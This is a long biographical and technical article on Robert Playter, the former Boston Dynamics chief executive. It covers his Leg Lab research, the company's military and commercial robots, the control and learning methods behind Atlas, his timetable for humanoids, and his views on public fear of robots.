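# Robert Playter on humanoid robots, public fear and refusing to weaponize robots

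## Playter's career and Boston Dynamics

Robert Playter is an engineer who worked for about three decades at Boston Dynamics, a robot maker in Waltham, Massachusetts, and was its chief executive from autumn 2019 until February 2026. The company is known for Spot, a four-legged robot that customers use mainly for industrial inspection; Stretch, which unloads boxes from trailers in warehouses; and Atlas, a humanoid, meaning a robot with two legs, a trunk and two arms. In October 2022, under Playter, Boston Dynamics wrote an open letter in which it and five other organisations pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots, which can do many different tasks in places not designed for them.

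Playter gave his views mostly in interviews as chief executive of Boston Dynamics. He discussed them at length in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Robert Playter*, a conversation of about two and a half hours covering topics from the company's early days to the fear of robots. By then he had spent years building legged robots with military research money and was trying to sell them to factories and warehouses.

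### The Leg Lab

Playter, a gymnast, was studying aerospace engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he joined the Leg Laboratory, a robotics research group. Marc Raibert had started the group at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 and moved it to MIT in 1986.

Most walking machines of that period balanced statically. They kept their centre of mass above the area between their feet, which let them stop at any moment without toppling but made them slow. By contrast, people and animals leave the ground when they run, and even when walking they tip forward during part of each step. Raibert wanted machines that balance dynamically, by falling and catching themselves with the next step. His first one had a single springy leg, like a pogo stick, and could not stand still.

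The controller for that hopper had three fairly separate jobs. It set the height of each hop by how hard the leg pushed, it kept the body upright by twisting the hip while the foot was on the ground, and it governed speed by choosing where the foot came down. The last of these is where the falling and catching happens. Suppose the body moves forward at speed v and the foot stays on the ground for a time T. The body travels roughly vT in that time, so a foot that lands vT/2 ahead of the hip will be the same distance behind it at take-off. The braking in the first half of the contact cancels the push in the second half, and the speed stays the same. To change speed, the controller moves the foot away from this neutral point:

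x = vT/2 + k(v − v\*)

x is how far ahead of the hip the foot lands, v\* is the speed the operator wants and k is a positive constant. If the machine is going too fast, the foot lands further forward and slows it, and if it is going too slowly, the foot lands short, so the body tips past it and picks up speed. A shove in the back needs no separate rule because it adds unwanted speed, which the next step corrects, much as a stumbling person sticks out a leg. Raibert's group later ran two-legged and four-legged machines on versions of the same rules.

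Playter programmed a two-legged robot to somersault in three dimensions without a supporting boom. Jessica Hodgins and Raibert had already made a two-legged robot somersault, but a boom held theirs to a single plane, so it could not fall sideways. PwC's *Boston Dynamics wants to change the world with its state-of-the-art robots*, an interview from about 2023, credits Playter with the world's first robot somersault, which is true only if you don't count the earlier one.

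A somersault is difficult because almost everything depends on the take-off. Once the robot is in the air, its angular momentum is fixed, so it can only change its rate of spin by changing shape, pulling its legs in to turn faster and extending them to slow down. Playter's 1994 doctoral thesis, *Passive Dynamics in the Control of Gymnastic Maneuvers*, also took up the layout somersault, in which the gymnast keeps the body straight. A straight body somersaults about its middle axis of inertia, and rotation about that axis is unstable. (A tennis racket flipped end over end nearly always picks up a half twist for the same reason.) Playter found that arms on springy shoulders could steady the body by swinging in response to the growing error, without a controller.

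### Simulation software and military robots

Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as an MIT spin-off. Sources disagree about when Playter joined. Wessling (2026), in *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*, gives 1994, the year of his doctorate. In a message that Wessling quotes, Raibert recalled working with Playter at the company for 27 years before handing over to him in 2019, which implies a 1992 start. Playter himself spoke of "30 years" to PwC in about 2023 and of "more than 30 years" in his farewell email, but neither figure settles the date. The most likely explanation is that he worked with the firm while still a student and joined it properly in 1994. No source confirms this, though 1994 is the only start year given explicitly.

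At first the company earned its money from simulation software, including animated human figures for military training programs. It turned to hardware with BigDog, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog or a small mule, designed to carry soldiers' loads over ground too rough for wheels. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, funded it from about 2003. A noisy petrol engine drove a hydraulic pump that powered the joints, and its control methods were based on the Leg Lab's. The company became famous for videos in which someone kicks BigDog and it staggers, steps sideways and recovers. They are also a fair demonstration of how a robot can keep its balance by adjusting where it places its feet.

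DARPA and the US Marine Corps then paid for a larger successor, the Legged Squad Support System (LS3), meant to carry 400 pounds for 20 miles behind a squad on foot. Marines tried it in the field in 2014 and found it too loud for troops trying to avoid detection, and the Marine Corps shelved it the following year.

Petman, the company's first full humanoid, came from a different military need. The Army wanted to test suits that protect soldiers against chemical weapons, and a motionless dummy does not strain the seams the way a moving person does. Petman walked, crouched and did calisthenics in the suits while simulating body heat and sweat. Boston Dynamics drew on its design for the first Atlas, which DARPA commissioned for a disaster-response competition.

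Two of these machines carried loads and the third was in effect a test dummy. None carried a weapon. But the Department of Defense was the customer that made the company's legged robots possible for roughly a decade, and Playter was a senior engineer and manager at the company throughout that time.

### Google, SoftBank and Hyundai

Google bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013. Playter told PwC that the purchase was "the initial catalyst" for thinking about products, including which industries could use the technology and what it would take to make a robot reliable outside a controlled setting. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was drawn to cheap robots for the home, but Playter thought expensive robots for industry had to come first. An industrial buyer can weigh a high price against the labour saved or danger avoided, and can train its staff, whereas a household wants something cheap that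 copes with stairs, pets and children from the first day. Everything the company sold under Playter followed the industrial route.

In 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to sell Boston Dynamics to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and the pressure to release products grew. Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, agreed to buy 80 percent of the company in December 2020 and closed the deal in June 2021, which is why accounts differ on the year of the purchase. SoftBank kept the rest, with a right to sell it to Hyundai later if Boston Dynamics had not listed on a US stock exchange.

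SoftBank used that right in July 2026, after further Hyundai investment had reduced its stake to 9.65 percent, according to Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Hyundai to buy SoftBank’s last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m*, had reported the $325 million price a month earlier. The other owners at that point were a joint investment firm of three Hyundai companies with 56.3 percent, the group's executive chair Chung Euisun, who personally held 22.5 percent, and the logistics company Hyundai Glovis with 11.25 percent. Once the sale goes through, Boston Dynamics will have no outside shareholders.

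### Chief executive, 2019–2026

Playter was vice president of engineering and then chief operating officer before he succeeded Raibert as chief executive. TechCrunch's *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down after 30 years* dates the handover to 2020, but Playter's email puts it in the autumn of 2019. A January 2020 news report, *Robot maker Boston Dynamics replaces CEO*, supports the earlier date. It says Raibert had stopped being chief executive late in 2019 and was becoming chairman.

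His task was to turn a laboratory into a business. The staff grew from 100 to 700 within a few years, and Playter told PwC that merging the mindsets of researchers and product people was among his biggest challenges. Researchers who had spent ten or fifteen years on advanced prototypes now had shipping deadlines. The product people he hired had to build sales and customer service departments from scratch, which meant working more slowly than they were used to. In March 2021 Boston Dynamics (2021) announced that Marc Theermann was joining from Google as chief strategy officer to run the commercial side.

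Boston Dynamics began selling Spot before it knew what customers would use it for. The first 100 went to selected customers from early 2019, and a wider launch followed in 2020. Playter admitted that industrial inspection had come as a surprise. Customers kept asking to attach thermal cameras, acoustic sensors and cameras that could read an analogue gauge, so the company built its tools around that work. Ontario Power Generation used a Spot with an arm to disconnect high-voltage equipment, which involves flipping up a guard, pressing a button and unscrewing a part. The utility did this without help from Boston Dynamics, whose engineers then bought the same equipment to practise on.

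Boston Dynamics kept a fleet of Spot robots walking around the clock to find rare faults, some of which appeared only after thousands of hours. The fleet logged about 1,000 miles and 1,500 hours of operation a week. The company also moved final assembly in-house because explaining each design change to a contract manufacturer had proved too slow.

Stretch had a much clearer market from the start. The company ran pilots with the logistics firms DHL and Maersk, and after each one it gave the customer a written account of what had failed and how it would respond. By the time of the PwC interview, it had agreements for hundreds of the robots and had just begun delivering them. Playter was more guarded about Spot. More than 1,000 were in use, but many orders had been for a few units, from innovation teams that were experimenting, and he did not want to claim success until individual customers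 were running tens or hundreds.

By October 2026 a Spot cost about $100,000 in its basic form and up to $300,000 with equipment, and the chip maker Intel was among its largest buyers, according to Estrada (2026), in *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*. *波士顿动力，等来救兵？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, put Boston Dynamics' losses from 2021 to 2025 at about 8.5 billion yuan, or roughly $1.2 billion, including some 2.6 billion yuan in 2025. When Playter left, the company said he had made a small research lab into "a successful business", which is true of its products and customers but not of its earnings. The losses alone do not show that Spot or Stretch failed, since the company was also paying to develop Atlas.

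By then Hyundai owned Boston Dynamics and was also its prospective main customer. In spring 2025 Boston Dynamics announced that Hyundai would buy tens of thousands of its robots over the next few years, and Playter appeared with Chung at a staff meeting to discuss the plans.

### Resignation and successors

Playter told staff by email on 10 February 2026 that he was stepping down, and his last day was 27 February. He called the decision "incredibly difficult" and gave no specific reason, but wrote that a new chief executive would bring the experience and energy for the next phase, in which the company had to mass-produce robots. Boston Dynamics said he planned to retire.

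In May, Jones (2026) reported in *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics* that the chief operating officer and the chief strategy officer had left after Playter, and that the chief technology officer, Aaron Saunders, had gone to Google DeepMind. Former employees told Jones that the board had pushed "the executives" out because it was unhappy with the company's shrinking lead over its competitors, and that Hyundai wanted working humanoids sooner. They said the company was making about four Atlas robots a month. Boston Dynamics replied that the changes would help it manufacture in volume.

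This anonymous testimony about a group of people makes it likely that the board wanted more speed than the old management was delivering. It does not establish that the board removed Playter, and Jones's own article says that he retired. Amanda McMaster, the chief financial officer who became interim chief executive, reorganised the entire company about two weeks into the job. She later made a remark that fits the complaint about pace, saying in an interview that Estrada reported, "We have been very slow to make it." While McMaster was in charge, Boston Dynamics announced a new 323,000-square-foot site in Waltham.

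Rohit Prasad became chief executive on 7 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026). The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026) reported that he had spent nearly 14 years at the research firm Raytheon BBN and then 12 years at Amazon, where he helped bring the voice assistant Alexa to market and later led work on the company's Nova AI models. Pearl (2026) pointed out in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now* that his background is in AI, not robotics. By contrast, two earlier chief executives came out of the Leg Lab. Hyundai wants a factory able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, more than six hundred times the rate that the former employees described.

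Playter seems to have done what the company said he would. Reports of Prasad's appointment mention Playter only as the predecessor who left in February, and include no new job for him or new comment from him. His farewell email is his last known public statement about the company.

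## His case for humanoid robots and robot learning

Playter made his fullest case for humanoids in April 2023, on episode 374 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. His company's humanoid, Atlas, was still a hydraulic research machine at the time, and the company sold only Spot and Stretch.

### Why two arms and two legs

Playter held that single-task robots work only in tightly controlled places. A robot arm in a car plant can repeat one motion all day because engineers have made sure that each part arrives in the same place at the same angle and that a fence keeps people out. A great deal of work happens in less controlled places, where a useful robot has to cope with surprises.

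He also wanted the robot to have two arms, because a single arm that picks up a part by the wrong end has to put it down and grasp it again, while two arms can turn it in the air or pass it from one hand to the other. He wanted to start in factories before moving to homes, for the same reasons of price and training that had shaped the company's other products.

Boston Dynamics made the fairly narrow claim that a robot of roughly human size and reach fits into existing workplaces, while its joints can bend however the engineers like. It did not claim that the human body is the best possible design. In April 2024 the company called the humanoid form "a useful design for robots working in a world designed for people", and added that Atlas would not keep to a human range of motion. Playter made a similar point in CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot* in January 2026: "Don't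 limit yourself to what people can do, but actually go beyond." The electric Atlas, for example, reverses direction by spinning its trunk 180 degrees over its legs.

Playter admitted that humanoids have two drawbacks. The first is that arms and legs are heavy, and a walking robot has to speed them up and slow them down on every stride, which uses energy and pushes the trunk the other way. Wheels avoid this because they turn continuously. The second is that a general-purpose machine isn't the best at any one task. A fixed arm will be better at welding, and Stretch will be better at emptying a trailer. A humanoid therefore makes economic sense only where the jobs are too varied, or change too often, to justify a special machine for each.

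His example of a surprise came from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, the disaster-response competition that led to the first Atlas. At the 2015 final in California, robots had to open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall and climb stairs, among other tasks, while their operators worked remotely over a deliberately unreliable data link. One robot reached for a door handle and missed. The error was small, but the robot fell over because it continued with its plan and made the turning motion as though it were holding the handle.

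### How Atlas kept its balance

The Atlas of 2023 ran several control loops at once. The fastest ran about 1,000 times a second, and in it each joint measured its own position and force and corrected itself. A whole-body loop ran about 100 times a second and calculated how all the joints should act together to keep the robot upright and on task. Vision ran more slowly because the computer had to turn camera images into a map of steps, edges and objects before the robot could use them.

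These speeds make sense given how quickly a standing robot falls. A robot with its centre of mass a metre above the ground tips like an upside-down pendulum, and a small lean grows about 2.7-fold every third of a second. The lean grows by only about 3 percent between two cycles of the whole-body loop, which is easy to correct, but it grows more than twentyfold over a full second.

A controller that waits for the lean to appear is therefore often too late. Atlas used model predictive control, in which the computer simulates the next second or two of motion and picks the best course of action. In outline, it solves this problem over and over:

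minimise ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_N, u_N), where xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

Here x is the robot's state at each moment (the positions and speeds of its parts), and u is the action it takes, such as the forces at its feet. The function f is a physical model that gives the next state, and ℓ is a penalty for things like leaning too far or missing the target. The computer finds the sequence of actions with the lowest total penalty, carries out the first one and discards the rest. Then it measures the robot's new state and plans again. This method plans for the whole body, including anything it is carrying, whereas the Leg Lab's rule for placing a foot covered one step of one leg.

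Playter's example was a 150-pound robot that picks up a 50-pound block. Assume that the robot holds the block 50 cm in front of its own centre of mass. The combined centre of mass then moves forward by

50 × 50 cm / (150 + 50) = 12.5 cm

That is a large part of the distance from ankle to toes on a human-sized foot. If the block has to stay where it is, the body must shift back by about 17 cm to cancel the effect. The robot falls backwards if it leans back too early and forwards if it leans back too late, so the controller has to plan the lean and the lift together.

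The real robot is heavier than the one in the example. The hydraulic Atlas of the mid-2010s weighed 180 pounds, according to ZME Science, and the electric one weighs 200 pounds, according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026). At 200 pounds the shift is 10 cm, so Playter's round number somewhat overstated the difficulty. But Boston Dynamics says the current Atlas can lift 110 pounds, and that load at the same distance would move the combined centre of mass by nearly 18 cm.

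Like the robot that missed the door handle, predictive control depends on an accurate model. If the block slips out of the robot's hands, the robot is left leaning back to balance a weight it no longer holds, and the controller has to detect this quickly. Engineers also have to describe each task in terms the controller can optimise, which is manageable for a backflip but very hard for folding a cloth.

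### From programmed motion to learned skills

In 2023 Playter described reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, as another tool for controlling robots, and he looked forward to skills that a robot's owner could download. The trial and error happens mostly in simulation, where a fall damages nothing. A neural network controls thousands of simulated robots, and engineers set up a score that rises when the robots behave as intended. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score, and the engineers then copy the network to a real robot.

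*60 Minutes* aired an example in January 2026. Correspondent Bill Whitaker did jumping jacks in a motion-capture suit, and more than 4,000 simulated Atlases practised copying them for six hours, according to American Bazaar. The simulation added slippery floors, slopes and stiff joints so that the network could not rely on perfect conditions. Even at real-time speed, that adds up to 24,000 hours of practice, or nearly three years. The real Atlas fell over when it tried a duck walk.

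Boston Dynamics' *Partnership will focus on using reinforcement learning* reports that Spot ran at 5.2 metres a second using reinforcement learning and a research kit the company developed with Raibert's Robotics and AI Institute. Spot's normal top speed is 1.6 metres a second. The two organisations then extended the work to Atlas, aiming to make movements learned in simulation work on the physical robot. Gulf News' *Boston Dynamics humanoid robot showcases full-body control* described a video of the later tests, which showed demanding balancing and movement. The video of successful runs is good evidence that Atlas can perform these movements, but it gives little evidence of how often the robot succeeds.

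Factories need robots to handle objects, not to run and jump. To teach Atlas to do this, Boston Dynamics turned to robot foundation models, large neural networks that are trained on many tasks and convert camera images and instructions into movement. In October 2024, it agreed to work on them with the Toyota Research Institute. Playter said in Boston Dynamics' *New Joint Research Agreement Combines World-Leading Teams in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the partners would speed up the development of general-purpose humanoids.

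The method relies on demonstrations in which an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and moves its hands, trunk and feet by moving their own. Staff check and label the recordings, and a network with 450 million parameters trains on all the tasks together. The robot takes in camera images and the positions of its joints 30 times a second. The network uses these and a written instruction to predict the next 48 actions, which cover 1.6 seconds. The robot usually carries out the first 24 before the network predicts again.

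Like predictive control, this method plans a second or two ahead and then replans, but it bases the plan on examples instead of a physical model. Atlas still uses a predictive controller to keep its balance and stop its limbs from colliding. The operator's commands go through this controller, and Boston Dynamics gave the neural network the same interface. The network sets target positions for the hands and feet, and the controller moves them there without letting Atlas fall.

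In the main test, Atlas emptied a cart of Spot parts. It folded the legs and put them on a shelf, pulled out a low bin for the face plates, then turned round and moved the remaining parts from another bin into a truck. Early versions of the network could not recover if a part fell on the floor or a lid closed. The engineers recorded demonstrations of how to recover and retrained the network, which learned to do so without a change to the algorithm. This is the company's best answer so far to the door-handle problem, though it covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to demonstrate.

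The team could also run the learned motions 1.5 to 2 times faster than the operator performed them, without much loss of performance. But the company published no success rates for any of these tasks. A manufacturer needs to know whether the robot drops one part in ten or one in ten thousand, and can't learn that from an uncut video.

The third partnership, with Google DeepMind, came in January 2026. Its purpose is to add DeepMind's foundation models to Atlas and give the robot what Boston Dynamics (2026) called "greater cognitive capabilities". The announcement contained aims but no measurements. Boston Dynamics also said that once one Atlas has learned a task, the company can copy that skill to the whole fleet, which is close to the downloadable skills Playter had described three years earlier.

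### The electric Atlas and Playter's timetable

Boston Dynamics replaced the hydraulic Atlas with an electric version in April 2024. Playter said in IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics’ Robert Playter on the New Atlas* that the company would sell the electric version for use in places "much more diverse than where you see Stretch". He expected it to handle heavy objects with complicated shapes, probably in manufacturing.

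The production version appeared at the Consumer Electronics Show (CES) in Las Vegas in January 2026. It has 56 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), three fingers on each hand and a reach of up to 2.3 metres. No wires cross its rotating joints, because wires there tend to break. It can lift 50 kg briefly and 30 kg continuously, and runs for about four hours on a charge, according to 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). When its charge runs low, the robot walks to a charging station and changes its own battery.

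In the press release, Playter said that Atlas would "revolutionize the way industry works". He was more careful in conversation. When CBS News asked him whether excitement about humanoids had got ahead of reality, he agreed that there was "definitely a hype cycle". He said that software can improve very fast, but the machines also have to be reliable and affordable, and that takes time. Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026) covered a CES panel where he said that his company had been making parkour videos ten years earlier and that "the hard stuff is useful work."

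Playter said in Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* that humanoids would start factory tests in 2026 and go into service in 2028, and that customers usually need two or three years to get used to working with robots. Together, these estimates suggest routine use by around 2030 or 2031. In Business Insider's *Boston Dynamics CEO says his humanoid robot will need to be able*, he said that before deployment, Atlas must be able to learn a new task within 48 hours. At a Lisbon conference in November 2025, he predicted that robots in homes were five to ten years away, according to *Robots could reach our homes within 10 years, says Boston Dynamics CEO* (Davies and Kroet, 2025).

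Playter worried most about China. He told *60 Minutes* that Boston Dynamics was still ahead technically but could fall behind because of the scale of Chinese investment. That same month AGIBOT, a Chinese maker of humanoids and other robots, had shipped more than 5,100 machines, according to The Robot Report.

### What Atlas was doing by late 2026

Atlas first did real work outside the laboratory in autumn 2025, when it practised sorting roof racks at Hyundai's car plant near Savannah, Georgia, without human help. By January 2026 the company had promised its entire output for the year to Google DeepMind and to a training centre at the same plant. That output was small, about fifty robots a year at the rate of four a month that former employees gave in the spring.

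The training centre began pilot operations in June and opened fully on 22 September. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* that Atlas is learning there to prepare materials and sort car parts into the order the assembly line needs them. Trainers steer the robots remotely to record demonstrations, so at least some of what looks like factory work is data collection. Hyundai plans a building about ten times as large for 2027.

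Playter's prediction of factory tests in 2026 has come true, and the 2028 date is still the official plan. Hyundai confirmed in July that Atlas would start with parts sequencing in Georgia in 2028 and move on to assembly by 2030. It is too early to judge his forecast about homes, and Boston Dynamics has not shown that Atlas meets the 48-hour condition.

Hyundai intends to put about 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia factories. Estrada reported a commitment to about 50,000 robots, which may include other models. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, so these orders show its confidence in Atlas but don't show that the robot pays for itself. According to Pearl, outside experts estimate that an Atlas now costs $130,000 to $140,000 to build, and expect that to fall to $30,000 once the company has made 50,000. The lower cost is supposed to justify making that many robots, but the company would have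 to make them first to reach it.

Atlas's first test outside the car industry will begin in early 2027 at GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, to find out which jobs the robot could do there. Atlas does not yet have a record comparable to that of Spot, which is much further along at the same company. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported that since April two Spots in Singapore had walked about 900 km and made more than 90,000 inspections, completing 99 percent of their missions.

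### The case for wheels

Factory floors are flat, and on a flat floor legs use extra energy, add parts that can fail and let the robot fall over. A wheeled base with two arms could use the same cameras, hands and neural networks. Boston Dynamics' own research supports this objection to legs. Its engineers also trained their network on a test stand consisting only of Atlas's upper body, which tied rope, flipped a bar stool, spread a tablecloth and handled a 22-pound car tyre without legs.

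Legs are also expensive. Estrada reported that actuators, the motors and gears that move the joints, make up about 70 percent of the cost of Atlas's parts. The research Atlas had 50 degrees of freedom and the test stand had 29. The other 21 are in the lower body and include the joints that carry the robot's whole weight. A wheeled base would replace them with only a few motors.

Other examples support the same conclusion. The robot from the South Korean university KAIST that won the 2015 DARPA challenge could kneel and roll on wheels built into its legs. Boston Dynamics tried to turn Handle, a balancing robot with wheeled legs, into a warehouse machine, then chose the simpler Stretch. At the Georgia plant, more than 1,000 industrial robots already work alongside nearly 1,500 people. A photograph in Hansen (2026), *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything*,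 shows wheeled robots carrying finished cars there at the end of the line.

Playter replied that humanoids suit the varied jobs left over by specialized machines, where objects differ and the robot has to reach around things. He never claimed that Atlas would beat Stretch at unloading boxes. The cart test gives his argument some support, since Atlas had to step, squat and stand with its feet wide apart to reach the low bins. Balancing also lets a robot fit through narrower gaps, because it can lean back to hold a load at arm's length. A wheeled robot that does not balance needs a wide or heavy base instead, and Stretch's is about the size of a pallet.

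But these advantages have to be worth the extra cost, and nobody has published a comparison of the two designs on the same job. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour for Atlas, said in John Koetsier's interview *Boston Dynamics* that legs are still better than wheels for many uses. He also named AI as the main bottleneck for humanoids. If he is right about AI, a buyer in a hurry might do better to put it on the cheaper body first.

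In November 2026 Boston Dynamics combined the two. Engineers replaced Atlas's feet with scooter wheels, with an adapter at each ankle, and set up the software to treat each wheel as an ankle joint that can turn without limit. A network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the whole body through conventional motor controllers. Atlas balanced on one wheel and landed a 360-degree spinning jump on its first attempt, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026).

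In *Atlas on wheels makes the case for hybrid locomotion*, O'Shei (2026) wrote that the experiment suggested a robot that rolls over open concrete to save its battery and steps over door thresholds and debris. Such a robot would keep most of what Playter wanted from legs and avoid much of the energy they use, but it would not save the cost of their actuators. Boston Dynamics says it will not sell the wheeled version, so the Atlas that starts work in 2028 will walk. Its first job will be carrying and sorting parts on a flat factory floor, which is one of the jobs where legs are hardest to justify.

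## Public fear of robots and of losing work to them

Playter thought fear could hold his industry back as much as cost or reliability. "The industry that we're hoping to build only exists if people trust robots," he told PwC. He had a commercial reason to want the fear to be unfounded, though that doesn't make his explanation of it wrong.

### Where the fear comes from

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, Playter said people had learned from a century of fiction to expect robots to turn on them. He traced this to *R.U.R.* (Rossum's Universal Robots), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek first staged in 1921. It introduced the word "robot" and ends with the robots taking over. Playter said the story has kept its audience because people love to be afraid.

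The play fits his argument less well than he suggested. Čapek's robots are artificial people made of living tissue, and their makers sell them in huge numbers as cheap labour. Before the robots revolt, workers attack them, and governments then arm them and use them as soldiers. People can worry about losing their jobs, or about who will arm the machines, without believing in a robot uprising.

Playter's second explanation was the way the robots move. He told CBS News's *60 Minutes* in 2021 that people "project intelligence and emotion" onto his robots because they have never seen machines move that way. In the same programme, Raibert distinguished athletic intelligence, which covers balance and posture, from cognitive intelligence, which covers planning and decisions. Atlas had mostly the athletic kind. It chose its own footsteps while a technician steered it by remote control, but it could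 not have gone to find someone a soda. Viewers assume that a robot able to run and jump over blocks could also do that, because a person could.

It takes very little movement for people to see a mind in an object. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Only one student described it almost entirely in terms of geometry. The others saw living things, usually people, chasing and fighting each other. But movement can also produce affection. Playter brought up AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which sold more than 100,000 units to people who treated it as a pet. Lifelike movement explains why people see a mind in a machine, but their fear of it must have another cause.

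Playter also blamed news pictures for this fear. He showed Fridman a *Wall Street Journal* article about ChatGPT illustrated with a frightening humanoid, and said the connection made him nervous. His complaint was fair in 2023, when Atlas had nothing to do with chatbots, but it is weaker now that Boston Dynamics is adding Google DeepMind's models to Atlas.

Fridman offered a counterexample from a recent ride through San Francisco in a driverless Waymo taxi, when people on the street made rude gestures at the car. He wasn't sure why, but suggested they might resent big technology companies or fear for jobs. A driverless car has no face or limbs, and hardly anyone learned to dislike such cars from plays about robots.

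Playter accepted that one fear had a real cause, because people had attached guns to robots they had bought. In a *POLITICO Tech* interview that Boston Dynamics summarised on its website, he called the idea of a robot takeover a fantasy fuelled by fear. His reason for dismissing it in 2021 was that robots have no agency and stay within "a narrow bound of their programming". By January 2026 he was pointing instead to how hard his engineers had to work to get robots to do even straightforward tasks. In a remark quoted in eWeek's *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Humanoid Robot Enters the Factory Floor*, he said that anyone who saw this would stop worrying about "sentience and rogue robots".

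That was a reasonable description of Atlas at the time. But Playter was responsible for improving the robot, and each improvement makes the description less reassuring.

The public may also be less frightened than he assumed. The European Commission's Eurobarometer survey on AI and the future of work, published in February 2025, covered about 26,000 people across the EU. More than 60 percent viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 84 percent said that AI there needs careful management. The survey treated robots and AI together, so it shows little about what people think of humanoids.

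### The viral videos

Most people know Boston Dynamics' robots only from its videos. Dazed's *How soon until Boston Dynamics’ viral robot dogs roam the streets?* (2021) counted 29 million views for the 2015 video that introduced Spot and 40 million for one a year later in which a smaller Spot slipped on a banana peel and got up. Another 29 million people had watched Spot dance. Under one video, a viewer jokingly asked the robots to tell their future generations "that we humans would love to live", alluding to the story of robots threatening human survival that Playter wanted people to forget.

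Playter defended the stunts as engineering. Many people had asked him why the company was teaching robots to do backflips, and he said it took courage to ignore the ridicule. Early attempts broke several robots, which showed the engineers which parts were weak and needed to be redesigned. The tools also improved. A new Atlas behaviour used to take six months to create, but by 2023 some took only days. In that year's video, Atlas throws a bag of tools up to a worker on scaffolding and finishes with a flip. Playter said the company made the video to show that the robot could move heavy things as well as do parkour.

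Raibert gave a similar defence of the dance video, which took 18 months. He told CBS News that new tricks force engineers to develop new tools, and that the dancing was also fun.

Boston Dynamics often presented its robots humorously. Two Spots held up a third so that it could put a bow on a Christmas tree, and BigDog walked into the sea in Thailand to beach music. Spot also appeared in a Super Bowl beer commercial, according to Bartneck's co-host in *The Story Of Boston Dynamics*, a podcast about human–robot interaction (Bartneck, 2022). Humour makes a robot look harmless, which suited Playter's aim of presenting robots as helpful. But a robot that appears to enjoy dancing can also lead people to think it has feelings, which is the mistake he complained about. Raibert said nothing was more gratifying than hearing that some viewers thought the dancing couldn't be real.

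The finished videos seldom showed how often the robots failed. CBS News reported there might be dozens of crashes for every success. One mechanic said a robot's bottom half sometimes broke off and hung from the top half by its hydraulic hoses. Playter told Fridman that there were plenty of videos of Atlas failing to make a jump, that they were fun to watch, and that "we don't always release those videos". The company did not hide all its failures, and The Robot Report noted that the *60 Minutes* segment included bloopers of Atlas.

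Viewers also can't always tell how much of a robot's behaviour a person is controlling. When Atlas made its first public appearance in January 2026, it got up off the floor, walked around a stage in Las Vegas and waved, while an engineer piloted it remotely from nearby, according to WBUR (2026). The demonstration still showed Atlas's balance, but it gave the audience no evidence of the robot's judgement.

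The roboticist Rodney Brooks explained in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) that when people see a machine perform a task, they mistakenly assume it has the general competence of a person who can do the same thing. Boston Dynamics' videos accurately show what a robot did, but viewers have to guess how competent it is in general.

Playter blamed fiction for the way people saw his robots, but Boston Dynamics' videos have also inspired frightening fiction. Charlie Brooker, who wrote the 2017 *Black Mirror* episode "Metalhead", in which a robot dog hunts people down, has said that he got the idea from watching them.

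### Checking a robot's work

Playter's main safety argument was that he can easily judge whether a robot he builds for a manual task is doing it correctly, and this did not depend on the robot being stupid. A chatbot's answer to a theoretical question is harder to judge because the user often has nothing to compare it with. He and Fridman agreed that physical reality is "a good verifier".

He added that societies have long-established regulators and certification procedures for machines, but no comparable experience with software that can spread around the world in an instant. He thought they should develop that experience, but that this work was no reason to delay robots.

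Fridman said that a superintelligent AI would be much less threatening inside a robot, because people could see it. This could easily be mistaken for Playter's view, but the automatic speaker labels at transcript.lol assign it to Fridman, and it fits his later remark that software is the greater danger. Playter added only that people would know whether the robot was doing what they had asked.

Playter was right that a box is either on the conveyor or it isn't. But he overstated the difference from software, since a computer can test a program or check a formal proof more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a warehouse. The bigger problem is that seeing a robot finish one task reveals very little about how it will do on the next thousand.

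Suppose a robot has a constant chance p of a serious failure in each hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If n hours pass without a failure, the highest value of p that is still plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5 percent, which works out at about

p ≈ 3/n

If the company's test fleet of Spots walked for a week without a failure, about 1,500 hours in total, that would rule out only failure rates above one in 500 hours. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 10,000 hours would take the whole fleet 20 weeks of walking without one. Playter knew this problem well, since the fleet's purpose was to find rare failures. He told PwC that the reliability work "has to be redone" when the design changes, and a company that keeps retraining its robots' neural networks is constantly changing the design.

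A robot can perform well and still have hidden faults. Playter called BigDog's walk into the sea a "great show", but nobody cleaned the robot properly afterwards, and the salt water had corroded it by the time it got home.

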